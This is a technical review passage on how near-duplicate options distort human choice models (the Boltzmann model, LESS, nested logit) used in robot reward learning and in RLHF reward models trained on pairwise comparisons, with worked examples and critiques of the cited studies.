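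p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(φ(ξ))) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ′) dξ′, with the integral running over all trajectories ξ′.

The similarity s is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is highest when the features are identical. The denominator measures how crowded the feature space is around ξ. A robot can't usually calculate the integral exactly, so Bobu's team used a sum over a finite sample of trajectories. If the sampling method produces more paths on the right, those paths get a larger discount, so LESS also makes up for uneven sampling.

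Dividing by the summed similarity is the same as subtracting its logarithm from the reward. C-logit makes the same subtraction for routes, so LESS is in effect C-logit with θ = 1 and similarity measured by closeness in feature space instead of shared road.

This form of discount works well with large numbers of near-duplicates. Suppose every pair of right-hand paths has similarity κ, where identical paths score 1, and none of them resembles the left path. Then m right-hand paths count as m / (1 + (m − 1)κ) options, which never exceeds 1/κ. If κ is 0.9, a hundred right-hand paths count as only 1.11 options, and people choose the left path 47% of the time. In nested logit, the left path's share would keep falling towards zero as more right-hand paths were added.

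### The kernel and its bandwidth

Bobu's team measured similarity with a Gaussian kernel:

s(ξ, ξ′) = [1 / (σ√(2π))] · exp(−d² / (2σ²)),

where d is the distance between the two trajectories in feature space and σ is the bandwidth. Two trajectories one bandwidth apart are 61% as similar as identical ones. At two bandwidths the figure is 14%, and at three it is 1%.

LESS corrects for similarity only when the bandwidth σ is intermediate. Each trajectory resembles only itself if σ is tiny, and resembles every other trajectory equally if σ is huge. In both cases the denominators are all equal, so they cancel and leave the Boltzmann model.

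For example, suppose trajectories have a single feature, their sideways position. The left path is at 0, the three right-hand paths are at 10, 11 and 12, and all four have the same reward. The table shows the left path's share at different bandwidths. It also shows the quantity, explained below, that Bobu's team proposed maximising to choose the bandwidth automatically.

| Bandwidth σ | Left path's share | Criterion for choosing σ |
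|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 28% | −0.4 |
| 1 | 38% | −1.8 |
| 2 | 46% | −3.6 |
| 3 | 48% | −5.0 |
| 5 | 44% | −6.6 |
| 10 | 31% | −8.1 |
| 100 | 25% | −16.6 |

The criterion is the sum, over all trajectories in the sample, of the logarithm of each trajectory's summed similarity. Maximising it amounts to fitting a smooth density to the sampled trajectories. But the printed formula counts each trajectory as its own neighbour. A trajectory's similarity to itself is 1/(σ√(2π)), which grows without limit as the bandwidth σ shrinks, so the criterion has no maximum. Maximising it pushes σ towards zero, and in that limit LESS reduces to the Boltzmann model unless some trajectories are exact duplicates.

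With several features and many trajectories, the printed formula can also have a lower peak at a larger bandwidth, so a search over a limited range could still return a usable value.

The usual remedy in density estimation is to leave each trajectory out of its own sum. Very small bandwidths then score badly, because no trajectory has any neighbours. In the example, the score now peaks at a bandwidth of about 6.3, which gives the left path 39% of choices. This is better than 25% but still well short of a half, because the isolated left path scores badly until the bandwidth is wide enough to reach the paths on the right. Both versions use only the positions of the trajectories and no data on people's choices, so there is no particular reason to expect either to find the distance at which people stop treating two paths as the same.

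### What the discount can't do

LESS has the same weakness as C-logit when the choice set changes. Suppose there are two equally good paths, one on each side of an obstacle, and a third is added that closely follows the right-hand path but clips the obstacle, so nobody takes it. The right-hand path's summed similarity nearly doubles, and the left-hand path's share rises from 1/2 to almost 2/3. This violates regularity, because adding an option has made an existing one more popular.

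If paths with similar features usually have similar rewards, the problem should be milder for trajectories than for routes, because useless paths will tend to lie far from good ones. Near an obstacle, however, a small change in a path can change its reward a lot.

LESS also reduces to the Boltzmann model when someone chooses between only two trajectories. Each trajectory's similarities to itself and to the other add up to the same total, so the totals cancel. LESS therefore can't explain why an extra dollar settles the choice between two Hawaiian holidays but barely affects the choice between Hawaii and Acapulco.

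### The online study

Bobu's team tested LESS in an online study. Participants saw a grid with a start, a goal and an obstacle, and had to choose a short path that avoided the obstacle. The control group saw two good paths, one on each side, that were mirror images of each other, and a longer path that went through the obstacle. The second group saw the same three paths plus two more on the right, which had the same colour, length and number of turns as the good path already there.

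The team recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three failed an attention test based on the path through the obstacle, which left 40 people in the control group and 37 in the other.

The control group showed how much people liked the left path relative to the right one, so the team could make predictions without knowing anyone's reward function. People in that group chose left over right at odds of about 0.9 to 1. With three equally good right-hand paths, the Boltzmann model predicts a left share of 0.9 / (0.9 + 3), or 23%. LESS divides the weight of each right-hand path by three, so it predicts the same left share as in the control group.

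| | Left path's share |
|---|---|
| Control group, observed | 47.5% |
| Two right-hand paths added, Boltzmann prediction | 23% |
| Two right-hand paths added, LESS prediction | 47.5% |
| Two right-hand paths added, observed | 41% |

The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction (χ² = 6.27, p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (χ² = 0.72, p = 0.4). With so few people, the second result could easily occur even if LESS were somewhat wrong. The team therefore ran an equivalence test to bound how far the true shares could plausibly be from each prediction. At the 5% level, the distance was at most 0.22 for LESS and 0.39 for the Boltzmann model. With two outcomes, this distance is √2 times the error in the left path's share, so the bounds correspond to errors of about 16 and 28 percentage points.

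The case against the Boltzmann model is weaker than the first test suggests, because that test treats the control group's 47.5% as exact. The percentages correspond to 19 of 40 people choosing left in the control group and 15 of 37 in the other. A likelihood-ratio test that allows for chance in both groups gives a p-value of about 0.08 for the Boltzmann prediction. The result agrees with the rectangle experiments, where people also partly merged similar options, but it wouldn't be convincing on its own.

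Neither model predicted how people would choose among the three right-hand paths. Both models implied an even split, but people somewhat preferred the path that visited the most squares in the rightmost column. When the team compared the predictions with the shares of all four paths, the Boltzmann model failed again (χ² = 9.72, p < 0.05) and LESS passed by a smaller margin (χ² = 5.76, p = 0.12). The equivalence bounds were 0.36 and 0.29, much closer together than before. (The team reported one degree of freedom for these tests, but four paths give three, which is also what the p-value of 0.12 implies.)

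The team suspected that people cared about something the models left out, such as distance from the obstacle. If so, both predictions were wrong to assume that the right-hand paths were equally good. If the favourite was one of the two added paths, it may have drawn some people away from the left because it was better. The drop from 47.5% to 41% therefore doesn't show that people only partly merged the right-hand paths, and chance could easily produce a drop of that size.

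The study also doesn't test the kernel or the bandwidth. To make the LESS prediction, the team assigned a density of one to the left path and three to each path on the right, which treats the right-hand paths as exact duplicates. This assumes that people see the side of the obstacle as important. If path length were the robot's only feature, all four paths would have identical features, and LESS would give each a probability of one quarter, just like the Boltzmann model. The features that determine similarity therefore can't always be the ones that determine reward.

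Asking people which trajectories are similar can reveal the features that matter to them. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people pick the two most similar of three trajectories, and trained a robot's features on the answers. LESS could measure distance in such a feature space.

Differences between people could also explain the result, because each participant saw only one set of paths. If nearly half the population strongly prefers going left, adding paths on the right will hardly affect the left path's share, even if each person follows the Boltzmann model exactly.

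### Later models in robotics

Few later robotics papers seem to have adopted LESS or tested it on new human choices. Bobu's dissertation reprints the online study with the same numbers, describes the study's choices as simplistic, and calls for further studies.

Robotics researchers have continued to use the Boltzmann model. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) bases its model of demonstrations on Luce's axiom. It creates a choice set by adding random noise to the person's demonstrated trajectory, so the alternatives are near-duplicates by design. LESS would give more weight to the alternatives on the edge of such a cluster than to those in the middle.

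Research on corrections has focused on other problems. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) reviews methods in which a robot treats a push on its arm as evidence of what the person wants. Later versions track the robot's uncertainty, handle clumsy pushes better, or combine corrections with demonstrations and rankings. The review doesn't mention a discount for similar trajectories.

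*I Know What You Meant* (2020) changes a different part of the Boltzmann model, the choice set. Many robots assume that a person could have produced any trajectory, but someone steering with a limited view of the obstacles could not have produced some of them. The proposed robot compares the demonstration only with trajectories that are similar to it or simpler. This may remove duplicates that the person never considered, but the remaining trajectories still count separately, however similar they are.

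*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) models people as choosing between policies, which are rules for acting in every situation, rather than between single trajectories. This lets the robot represent someone who keeps making the same mistake, which it couldn't do if it treated the errors on each trajectory as independent. The model is meant to capture these systematic mistakes rather than to account for similarity.

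A kernel on trajectory features doesn't necessarily discount duplicates either. Five years before LESS, *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Audiffren, Valko and colleagues, 2015) used a very similar Gaussian kernel to penalise reward functions that give very different rewards to similar trajectories. This kernel affects which reward function the robot infers, but the Boltzmann model still counts every trajectory in full.

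A nested model is another possible remedy. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), which gives axioms for the Boltzmann model, identifies the similarity effect as the main way that independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) fails, and recommends nested logit when IIA fails. In robotics, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a model with a similar structure, but it was designed to infer a person's intentions from one to three demonstrations, not to handle duplicates.

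Their model has two stages. The person first chooses a plan, such as placing a mug directly on a coaster or pulling the coaster closer first, and then a trajectory that carries it out. The robot's planner proposes trajectories for each plan, and the plan's score is

Z(plan) = the average of exp(−β₁ · cost) over the proposed trajectories, where those that fail count as zero.

The person then chooses a plan with probability proportional to Z(plan)^(β₂/β₁). β₁ measures how consistently the person picks good trajectories within a plan, and β₂ measures how consistently they pick good plans.

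This model resembles nested logit with plans as the nests and λ = β₂/β₁, but it takes an average where nested logit takes a sum. With a sum, three equally good right-hand paths would make going right 3^λ times as attractive as one would. The average is the same for three such paths as for one. If the two plans are going left and going right, the left path keeps its share of 1/2 and each right-hand path gets 1/6, as in LESS.

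Zandonati and colleagues deliberately keep some of the effect of having many good paths. If half of the trajectories proposed for a plan hit something, Z is half what it would otherwise be. They argue that people prefer plans with many near-optimal ways to carry them out over plans that work only if one particular movement goes right. This is a reason not to ignore similar trajectories completely. Someone with an unsteady hand may sensibly choose the side of an obstacle with more room, even if the best path on each side is equally good. LESS would discount the extra paths on that side, so it would not account for this choice unless the reward already included the risk of a slip.

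The two-stage model merges trajectories within a plan, but it doesn't merge similar plans. If the planner lists two nearly identical plans, each counts in full, so the bus problem recurs among plans. The system raised success rates by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three, compared with systems that used a vision-language model's plan without checking whether the plan made the person's behaviour rational. However, those systems differed from this one in many other ways, so the gains don't show that averaging over trajectories describes people better than summing over them.

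## How do duplicates distort the preferences a robot infers?

A robot that can predict what a person would choose under each possible reward function can also work backwards, from what the person chose to what they probably want. The usual method is Bayesian inference. The robot starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis θ about the person's rewards, watches the person demonstrate a trajectory ξ, and updates:

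P(θ | ξ) ∝ P(θ) · exp(R(ξ, θ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(R(ξ′, θ)) sums over every trajectory ξ′ the person could have chosen.

The alternatives affect the inference only through the normalizer Z(θ), the denominator of the Boltzmann model. A high reward for the chosen trajectory is weak evidence for θ if every other trajectory would have earned just as much under θ. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) gives the example of a robot learning whether a person wants a cup held upright or on its side. In this example, the "upright" hypothesis assigns the higher reward at every angle, so a robot that leaves out Z will favour "upright" even if the person holds the cup on its side.

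*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) describes the normalizer as a kind of average reward over all possible trajectories. A demonstration supports a hypothesis about the reward if, under that hypothesis, the demonstration earns more than this average. Duplicate trajectories change the average and so distort the inference.

### Nine paths against one

Suppose a person can take any of ten paths. Nine are duplicates, called D, and the tenth, S, is different. The robot initially assigns equal probability to two hypotheses. Either the person prefers D, with a reward of 1 for D and 0 for S, or the person prefers S, with the rewards reversed.

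Under the Boltzmann model, Z is 9e + 1, or about 25.5, if the person prefers D, and 9 + e, or about 11.7, if the person prefers S. Someone who prefers D takes a particular D path 10.7% of the time, and someone who prefers S takes it 8.5% of the time, so seeing that path favours "prefers D" by only 1.25 to 1. Someone who prefers D takes S 3.9% of the time, and someone who prefers S takes it 23.2% of the time, so seeing S favours "prefers S" by 5.9 to 1.

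If the robot merges the duplicates, there are two options, so the normalizer Z is e + 1 under both hypotheses and cancels. Either choice then gives odds of e to 1.

| The person takes | Boltzmann model | Duplicates merged |
|---|---|---|
| A D path | 1.25 to 1 for "prefers D" | 2.72 to 1 for "prefers D" |
| S | 5.9 to 1 for "prefers S" | 2.72 to 1 for "prefers S" |

The duplicates multiply the odds that the person prefers S by 25.5/11.7, or about 2.17, whichever path the person takes. This factor approaches e as the number of copies grows. With many copies, seeing the person take a D path gives the robot almost no evidence about their preference, while seeing them take S is evidence of about 7.4 to 1 that they prefer S.

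These errors don't average out over many demonstrations. Someone who prefers D and treats the nine paths as one option takes D about 73% of the time and S about 27%. After seven D paths and three S paths, a robot that merges duplicates puts the odds that the person prefers D at 55 to 1. A robot using the Boltzmann model puts the odds that they prefer S at 43 to 1, and more demonstrations in the same proportions make it more certain of the wrong answer.

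Even if the robot could consider any difference in reward, it would eventually conclude that S is better than D by ln 9 − 1, or about 1.2, when D is really better by 1. The Boltzmann model predicts that nine copies of an option will be chosen as often as a single copy with ln 9 added to its reward. When they aren't, the robot infers that each copy is worth less.

Merging the duplicates causes the opposite error if the person actually follows the Boltzmann model. Such a person takes a D path 96% of the time, so the robot infers that D is better by 3.2.

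### Shortcuts for the normalizer

A robot arm can't add up the rewards of infinitely many trajectories, so it has to approximate Z. Hoegerman and Losey sort the existing methods into three groups, each of which treats duplicates differently: ignoring Z, sampling trajectories, and using only the best trajectory.

Ignoring Z is safe only if Z is the same under every hypothesis, as it is with one D path and one S path but not with nine D paths. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, with the weights forming a vector of length one, Hoegerman and Losey say that Z is constant exactly when the trajectories' features form a sphere centred at zero. But the trajectories must also be spread evenly over the sphere, and duplicates can make them uneven. With a single feature, the sphere is the two points 1 and −1. If nine trajectories are at 1 and one is at −1, Z is 24.8 for a weight of 1 and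 6.0 for a weight of −1.

Sampling replaces Z with the average of exp(R) over randomly chosen trajectories. If every trajectory is equally likely to be sampled, about nine in ten of the sample will be D paths, so the estimate has the same duplication problem.

The third method replaces Z with exp(R) for the best trajectory alone. Extra copies don't change the maximum, so in the worked example this method gives 2.72 to 1 for either choice, as merging does. But it is meant to approximate the Boltzmann model for very consistent people, and it ignores distinct alternatives as well as duplicates.

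Hoegerman and Losey's own method, Double Metropolis-Hastings, avoids calculating Z. For each reward function it considers, it simulates a trajectory that a person with those rewards might choose, and uses it to make the normalizers cancel. The method gave the most accurate inferences in three simulated tasks, with 100 simulated people in each. But the simulated people followed the Boltzmann model, so the simulations don't test what happens when real people merge duplicates. In that case, a more accurate calculation would reproduce the Boltzmann model's mistake more closely, not correct it.

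### Does the Boltzmann model over-learn from unusual paths?

*LESS is More*, which introduced the discount for similar trajectories, argues that a robot using the Boltzmann model learns too little from demonstrations in crowded regions of feature space and too much from those in sparse regions. The worked example fits this claim. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the part about sparse regions plausible but not obvious, and checked it mathematically.

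Shah simplifies the problem by sorting trajectories into clusters with identical features. If cluster c contains n(c) trajectories, the probability of one of them is

P(ξ | θ) = [p(c) · exp(R(c, θ)) / Σ p(c′) · exp(R(c′, θ))] · [1 / n(c)], where the sum runs over all clusters c′.

In the merged model, p(c) is the same for every cluster, while in the Boltzmann model it is proportional to n(c). The Boltzmann model therefore acts like a merged model with a prior that favours large clusters.

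This suggests a simple argument for over-learning: the Boltzmann model makes a choice from a small cluster more surprising, so the robot should update more strongly when it sees one. Shah points out that the argument fails, because an update depends on how probable the choice is under one hypothesis relative to another. The odds between hypotheses θ₁ and θ₂ after a choice from cluster c are

prior odds · exp(R(c, θ₁) − R(c, θ₂)) · [Σ p(c′) · exp(R(c′, θ₂)) / Σ p(c′) · exp(R(c′, θ₁))].

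The chosen cluster's p(c) cancels except where it appears in the two sums. Only the last factor, the ratio of normalizers, differs between the models.

Shah concludes that over-learning is still likely but not guaranteed. Suppose the person chooses from a small cluster that has a higher reward under θ₁ than under θ₂. The Boltzmann model gives this cluster little weight in the normalizers, which tends to make the normalizer for θ₁ relatively small and push the odds too far towards θ₁. But the other clusters also affect the normalizers, so this does not always happen.

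A third kind of path can reverse the result. Suppose S and the nine D paths all avoid a laptop, while another path, T, passes over it. One hypothesis gives a reward of 1 for avoiding the laptop and 0 for passing over it, and the other reverses these rewards. If the person takes S, the merged model favours the first hypothesis by 1.99 to 1, but the Boltzmann model does so by only 1.23 to 1. Although S has no duplicates, a robot using the Boltzmann model learns too little from the choice, because the hypothesis that gives S a high reward also gives high rewards to the nine D paths.

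Shah's analysis takes the merged model's update as the correct one. Whether people really merge similar trajectories is a separate question.

### Simulated demonstrations

In *LESS is More*, Bobu's team tested how much the choice of model affects what a robot infers. Simulated people moved through a grid containing two objects, and the robot had to learn whether they wanted to be near each object or far from it. For each of eight reward functions, the team drew 150 sets of demonstrations from the Boltzmann model and 150 from LESS. The robot then analysed each set with both models.

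The robot gave more probability to the true reward function when it used the model that had generated the demonstrations (p < .001 in both cases). It was also more likely to rank the true function first. Using either model when the other generated the demonstrations therefore makes the robot's inferences worse. The simulations can't show which model real people follow, and the team's only evidence on that was its small online study.

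Two sets of demonstrations show how LESS and the Boltzmann model differ. In the first, the demonstrations lay in a crowded region, and LESS identified the right reward function with confidence, while the Boltzmann model left many explanations open. In the second, two demonstrations passed closer to the bottom object and lay in a fairly crowded region, while the rest lay in a sparse one. The Boltzmann model gave almost no weight to those two and inferred that the person wanted to avoid both objects. LESS left open both that explanation and a wish to avoid only the top object.

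The Boltzmann model's answer in the second case was correct only by luck. The team notes that if the two paths near the bottom object had been in the sparse region instead, the model would have assigned high probability to the wrong answer.

In another test, the simulated people judged similarity partly by a path's average horizontal and vertical position, which didn't affect its reward. The robot had no record of these features. LESS still outperformed the Boltzmann model (p < .001), but LESS had again generated the demonstrations, which gave it an advantage. The team acknowledges that the missing features could reverse the result in the worst case. If these features make every path look distinct to the person, the person's choices approach the Boltzmann model's predictions even though LESS generated them.

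### Demonstrations on a robot arm

The team also recruited 12 people to guide a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. The three tasks were to keep the arm close to the table, away from a laptop, and away from the person's body. The robot compared each demonstration with a random sample of 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 trajectories. As with sampled routes, the inferred preferences can depend on which alternatives are in the sample, so the team repeated the inference with ten different samples of each size and measured how much the ten results varied.

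In the laptop task, LESS produced more consistent results than the Boltzmann model with samples of 10, 30 and 100 trajectories (p < .001 for each), but the difference disappeared at 300 and 1,000. The table task showed the same trend. In the task about the person's body, the only significant difference between the models was at 1,000 trajectories.

However, consistent inferences aren't necessarily accurate. A robot that ignored the demonstration would give the same answer every time and get a perfect score. The measure also can't detect errors caused by duplicates alone, without sampling variation. In the worked example, every large sample would contain about 90% D paths, so the Boltzmann model would make nearly the same mistake each time. The study therefore shows that LESS can compensate for chance variation in small samples, but not that it infers people's preferences more accurately.

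The result reversed when the team pooled all 12 demonstrations of a task, as a designer might do to learn what the average user wants, and LESS gave less consistent answers than the Boltzmann model. In the laptop task, the Boltzmann model did better with the smallest samples, and the disagreement under both models shrank towards zero as the samples grew.

The team's explanation is that at least one of 12 demonstrations is likely to fall in a sparse region, and such demonstrations dominate Boltzmann inference. If the demonstrations in sparse regions all support the same reward function, the inferred reward is stable. But this stability could result from over-learning, like the growing confidence in "prefers S" after three S paths out of ten. The team says it is unclear whether LESS is less accurate with pooled data or only less consistent.

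### Corrections

People also reveal what they want by pushing a robot's arm or switching the robot off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all such feedback as a choice, and the kinds of feedback differ mainly in what the robot assumes the person could have done instead.

| Feedback | Assumed choice set |
|---|---|
| Comparing two trajectories | The two trajectories |
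| Demonstrating a task | Every possible trajectory |
| Pushing the arm | Every possible push |
| Supplying an improved trajectory | The improved trajectory and the robot's own |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing |

For a push, the robot also needs a rule that turns each possible push into a trajectory. The usual rule bends the planned path smoothly through the point where the person moved the arm.

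How much the robot learns from an action can depend on which options it assumes the person had. Suppose the robot plans to follow a D path and the person pushes it onto S. If the robot assumes the person was choosing only between the planned path and the new one, it infers odds of 2.72 to 1 that the person prefers S. If it assumes the person could have pushed it onto any of the ten paths, and ignores the effort of pushing, the odds are 5.9 to 1.

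Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, start from the wider choice set. In their model, the person picks a trajectory that has a high reward but stays close to the planned one. To learn while the arm is still moving, the robot approximates the normalizer using the planned trajectory, which gives

P(corrected | planned, θ) ≈ exp(R(corrected, θ) − R(planned, θ) − effort).

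No other trajectory appears in this formula, so adding copies of the alternatives can't change the result. The formula still isn't neutral about duplicates, because it effectively treats the planned path as if it outnumbered everything else. In the example, it gives odds of e² to 1, or 7.4 to 1, for "prefers S", the value the Boltzmann model approaches as the number of copies of D grows without limit.

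The practical effect is smaller than these odds suggest, because the robot adjusts the weight on each feature after each push rather than choosing between two fixed hypotheses. Each adjustment is proportional to the difference between the corrected and planned trajectories, scaled by a step size that the designer sets.

The more immediate difficulty with corrections is that one push changes several features. Someone who moves a mug closer to the table may tilt it by accident, so Losey and colleagues propose a version in which the robot updates only the feature the person most likely meant to change.

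*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* instead keeps the robot's motion fixed and lets the person move objects. Dragging the robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge and any cup nearby, but moving the laptop changes only the laptop's position. In a test with a cup beside the laptop, none of the models inferred from arm movements that only the laptop mattered, but one came close when the laptop was moved instead. The researchers generated these examples themselves, so the test doesn't show how ordinary users would edit a scene.

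Another approach is to turn a correction into pairwise preferences. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people and assumed each person preferred the corrected path to the one the robot had planned. These preferences worked particularly well for inferring the person's goal. Preferences based on the robot's behaviour before the person stepped in better predicted when people would intervene.

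Comparing options in pairs avoids counting similar alternatives, but it can duplicate the evidence. One version compares the two paths at 30 matching points, so a single correction yields 30 preferences that aren't independent of each other. When inferring a goal, Wang and Fitzgerald average the evidence over the preferences, so a correction doesn't count for more just because it yields more pairs.

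### When the robot assumes the wrong choice set

A robot that counts nine paths where the person sees one is wrong about which options the person is choosing between, and this error can also occur without duplicates. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging kept them from noticing a cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both bags will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

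They simulated people who demonstrated paths through grids containing lava, and gave the robot the wrong set of available paths. The table shows how much worse the robot then performed, on average, than with the right set. A negative number means it performed better.

| Robot's assumed choice set | Could the person choose the best path in either set? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
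| Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too large | No | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.06 |

The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's set with the robot's turns one kind of error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero if the person would pick the same option from either set and each pair of sets is equally likely with the two sets swapped.

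Losses are greatest when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes were available. The robot then infers the opposite of what the person wants. In one example, the person could choose only between two long paths through lava and took the slightly better one. The robot assumed that shorter and safer paths were available and concluded that the person liked both lava and long journeys.

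Duplicates belong in the second row, since the robot's set is too large but the person can still choose the best path. The average of −0.04 doesn't show that duplicates are harmless, because the simulated people always took their best available path and the sets were random selections rather than many copies of one path. In the worked example, if the person preferred D and never took S, the Boltzmann robot would still reach the right answer, but more slowly. The robot got the wrong answer because it gave too much weight to the person's occasional choice of S.

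Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards a large assumed choice set, but *I Know What You Meant* recommends a small one. In its example, a person with a joystick tries to keep a coffee cup upright but can't avoid spilling at least 75% of the coffee. A robot that assumes the person could have demonstrated anything infers that they wanted to spill it. The paper proves that, for people who always choose their best available option, too large a set can make the robot certain of the wrong reward function. With too small a set, the robot at worst learns nothing.

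The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. In the table, a choice set that is too large does harm when the person cannot demonstrate the best path, as with the coffee drinker. In a study with 10 students, the smaller choice set led to more accurate inferences and better robot behaviour, but the researchers had designed all three tasks so that nobody could demonstrate the ideal movement.

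Waiting for people to reveal their choice set isn't practical either. Suppose someone can demonstrate only two trajectories, one with 1 more unit of reward than the other, and has a consistency constant of 5. After 50 demonstrations, the chance that the robot has seen the worse one is only 29%.

Economists face the same problem when they infer preferences from purchases. Aguiar and Kashaev found in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) that ignoring differences in which breakfast cereals shoppers consider can bias estimates of their preferences. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) points out the extreme case, in which someone with only one option reveals nothing about their preferences by choosing it.

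Even a correctly recorded choice set can mislead if it depends on what the person likes. If people who like buses tend to live near several bus routes, commuters with more buses available will take them more often, even if adding a bus never changes anyone's choice. The data could then seem to support the Boltzmann model's prediction about duplicates. Tomlinson and Ugander (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, found this kind of confounding in widely used datasets. Correcting for it made hotel bookings and commuting choices more consistent with rational utility maximisation.

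### How sensitive is the inferred reward?

No model of human choice is exactly right, and small errors in the model can cause large errors in the reward a robot infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts but have very different rewards from the ones the robot infers. The proof works by altering the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

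They also prove a more encouraging result. If the logarithm of each choice probability is a sufficiently curved, concave function of the reward parameters, the expected squared error in the inferred parameters is at most a constant times the average divergence between the model and the person's behaviour. Improving the model therefore lowers the upper bound on the error.

This result applies to the worked example if the only unknown is the difference in reward between D and S, and that difference lies within a fixed range. But the model's error isn't small here. The Boltzmann model gives S a probability of 4%, but someone who merges the duplicates chooses it 27% of the time, and the inferred difference in reward is off by ln 9, or about 2.2.

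*Human irrationality* (2021) found that a robot can often cope with irrational behaviour if it knows what kind of irrationality to expect. In simulations, wrongly assuming that people followed the Boltzmann model made the robot's inferences worse by far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small nearby reward because they don't see a larger one further away. A robot using the Boltzmann model assumes that they considered both, and infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

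## Do duplicates distort reward models trained on pairwise comparisons?

A robot that watches a demonstration has to guess what else the person could have done. Developers of language models usually avoid that guess by showing an annotator two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. The Boltzmann model's contradictions need at least three options, so duplicates do no harm in these comparisons if all annotators have the same rewards. If their rewards differ, copies of one response can change which of the other responses ranks highest.

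The comparisons train a reward model, usually a neural network that gives each response y a score r(y). It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model for two options:

P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Developers train the reward model to give responses the scores that make the annotators' choices most likely. They then tune the language model to produce high-scoring responses without drifting too far from its starting point, and call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal result, in which the tuned model produces a response y with probability proportional to π(y) · exp(β · r(y)), where π(y) is the response's probability before tuning, r(y) is its score, and β sets how strongly the tuning favours high scores.

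### One set of rewards, or several

If a single Bradley-Terry model describes every annotator, the true rewards predict the right odds for every pair, including pairs that contain a copy. With enough data, the estimates therefore converge to the true rewards whether or not there are copies.

Now suppose that 70% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 30% rank them B, C, A. Everyone always picks the response they rank higher. A beats B and C in 70% of comparisons each, so its win rates add up to 1.4. B beats A in 30% of comparisons and C in 100%, so its win rates add up to 1.3. The table shows what happens when the data also include an exact copy of C, with annotators choosing between the two copies at random.

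| | A's total | B's total | Total for each C | Fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One C | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.3 | A ahead of B by 0.16 |
| Two Cs | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.8 | B ahead of A by 0.27 |

No annotator has changed their mind, and 70% still think A is the best response. B overtakes A because B always beats the second C, while A beats it only 70% of the time.

Tuning magnifies these small gaps. With β at 10, it multiplies the odds of A against B by about 5 when there is one C, and divides them by about 14 when there are two.

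The three pairs violate the Product Rule, since multiplying the choice probabilities around the triangle gives 0.7 · 1 · 0.3 = 0.21 in one direction and 0 in the other. No set of rewards can fit all three pairs exactly, so the fitted rewards are a compromise between them. Copying C gives the comparisons with C more influence on the fitted rewards.

### Ranking by win rate

The win totals predict the order of the fitted rewards for a general reason. Developers usually add a penalty of (λ/2) · Σ r(x)² to the training loss, which keeps the scores finite. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that this condition links each response's score to its win rates. In terms of totals, it is

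x's total of observed win rates = λ · r(x) + x's total of predicted win rates.

Both totals count x as beating itself half the time. The right-hand side rises with r(x), so a response with a higher observed total always gets a higher score. Ernst Zermelo found a version of this identity in 1929 while rating tournament players. The result assumes that the data cover every pair equally and that each response can have any score, regardless of the others' scores.

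In practice, the responses are often random draws from a language model. Halpern and colleagues therefore define a response's win rate as its chance of beating another random draw. In the example, B overtakes A once C makes up more than 40% of the draws. Deleting exact copies won't prevent this if C appears in many wordings. Halpern and colleagues expect such near-duplicates to be common, because a language model tends to give a few substantively different answers to a prompt and phrase each in many ways.

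### Clones in elections

Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower. Voting theorists have long known that similar candidates can change who wins under this method.

In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed a criterion called independence of clones. A group of candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. Under this criterion, removing one clone must not change whether a given candidate outside the group wins, or whether the winner comes from the group. The Borda count fails it.

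Clones in this sense need not be duplicates. B and C in the example are clones because nobody ranks A between them, but everyone prefers B to C. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) gives the example of two extremists from opposite sides of politics, who are clones if every voter puts them both last.

### Robustness to near-copies

Procaccia and colleagues adapted Tideman's idea to reward models, where the whole set of scores matters and exact copies are rare. They call a training method robust to approximate clones if it meets the following condition. For any tolerance δ, however small, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one

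- changes no existing score by more than δ, and
- gives the two near-copies scores within δ of each other.

They require this only when the observed win rates equal the true ones, so that chance plays no part.

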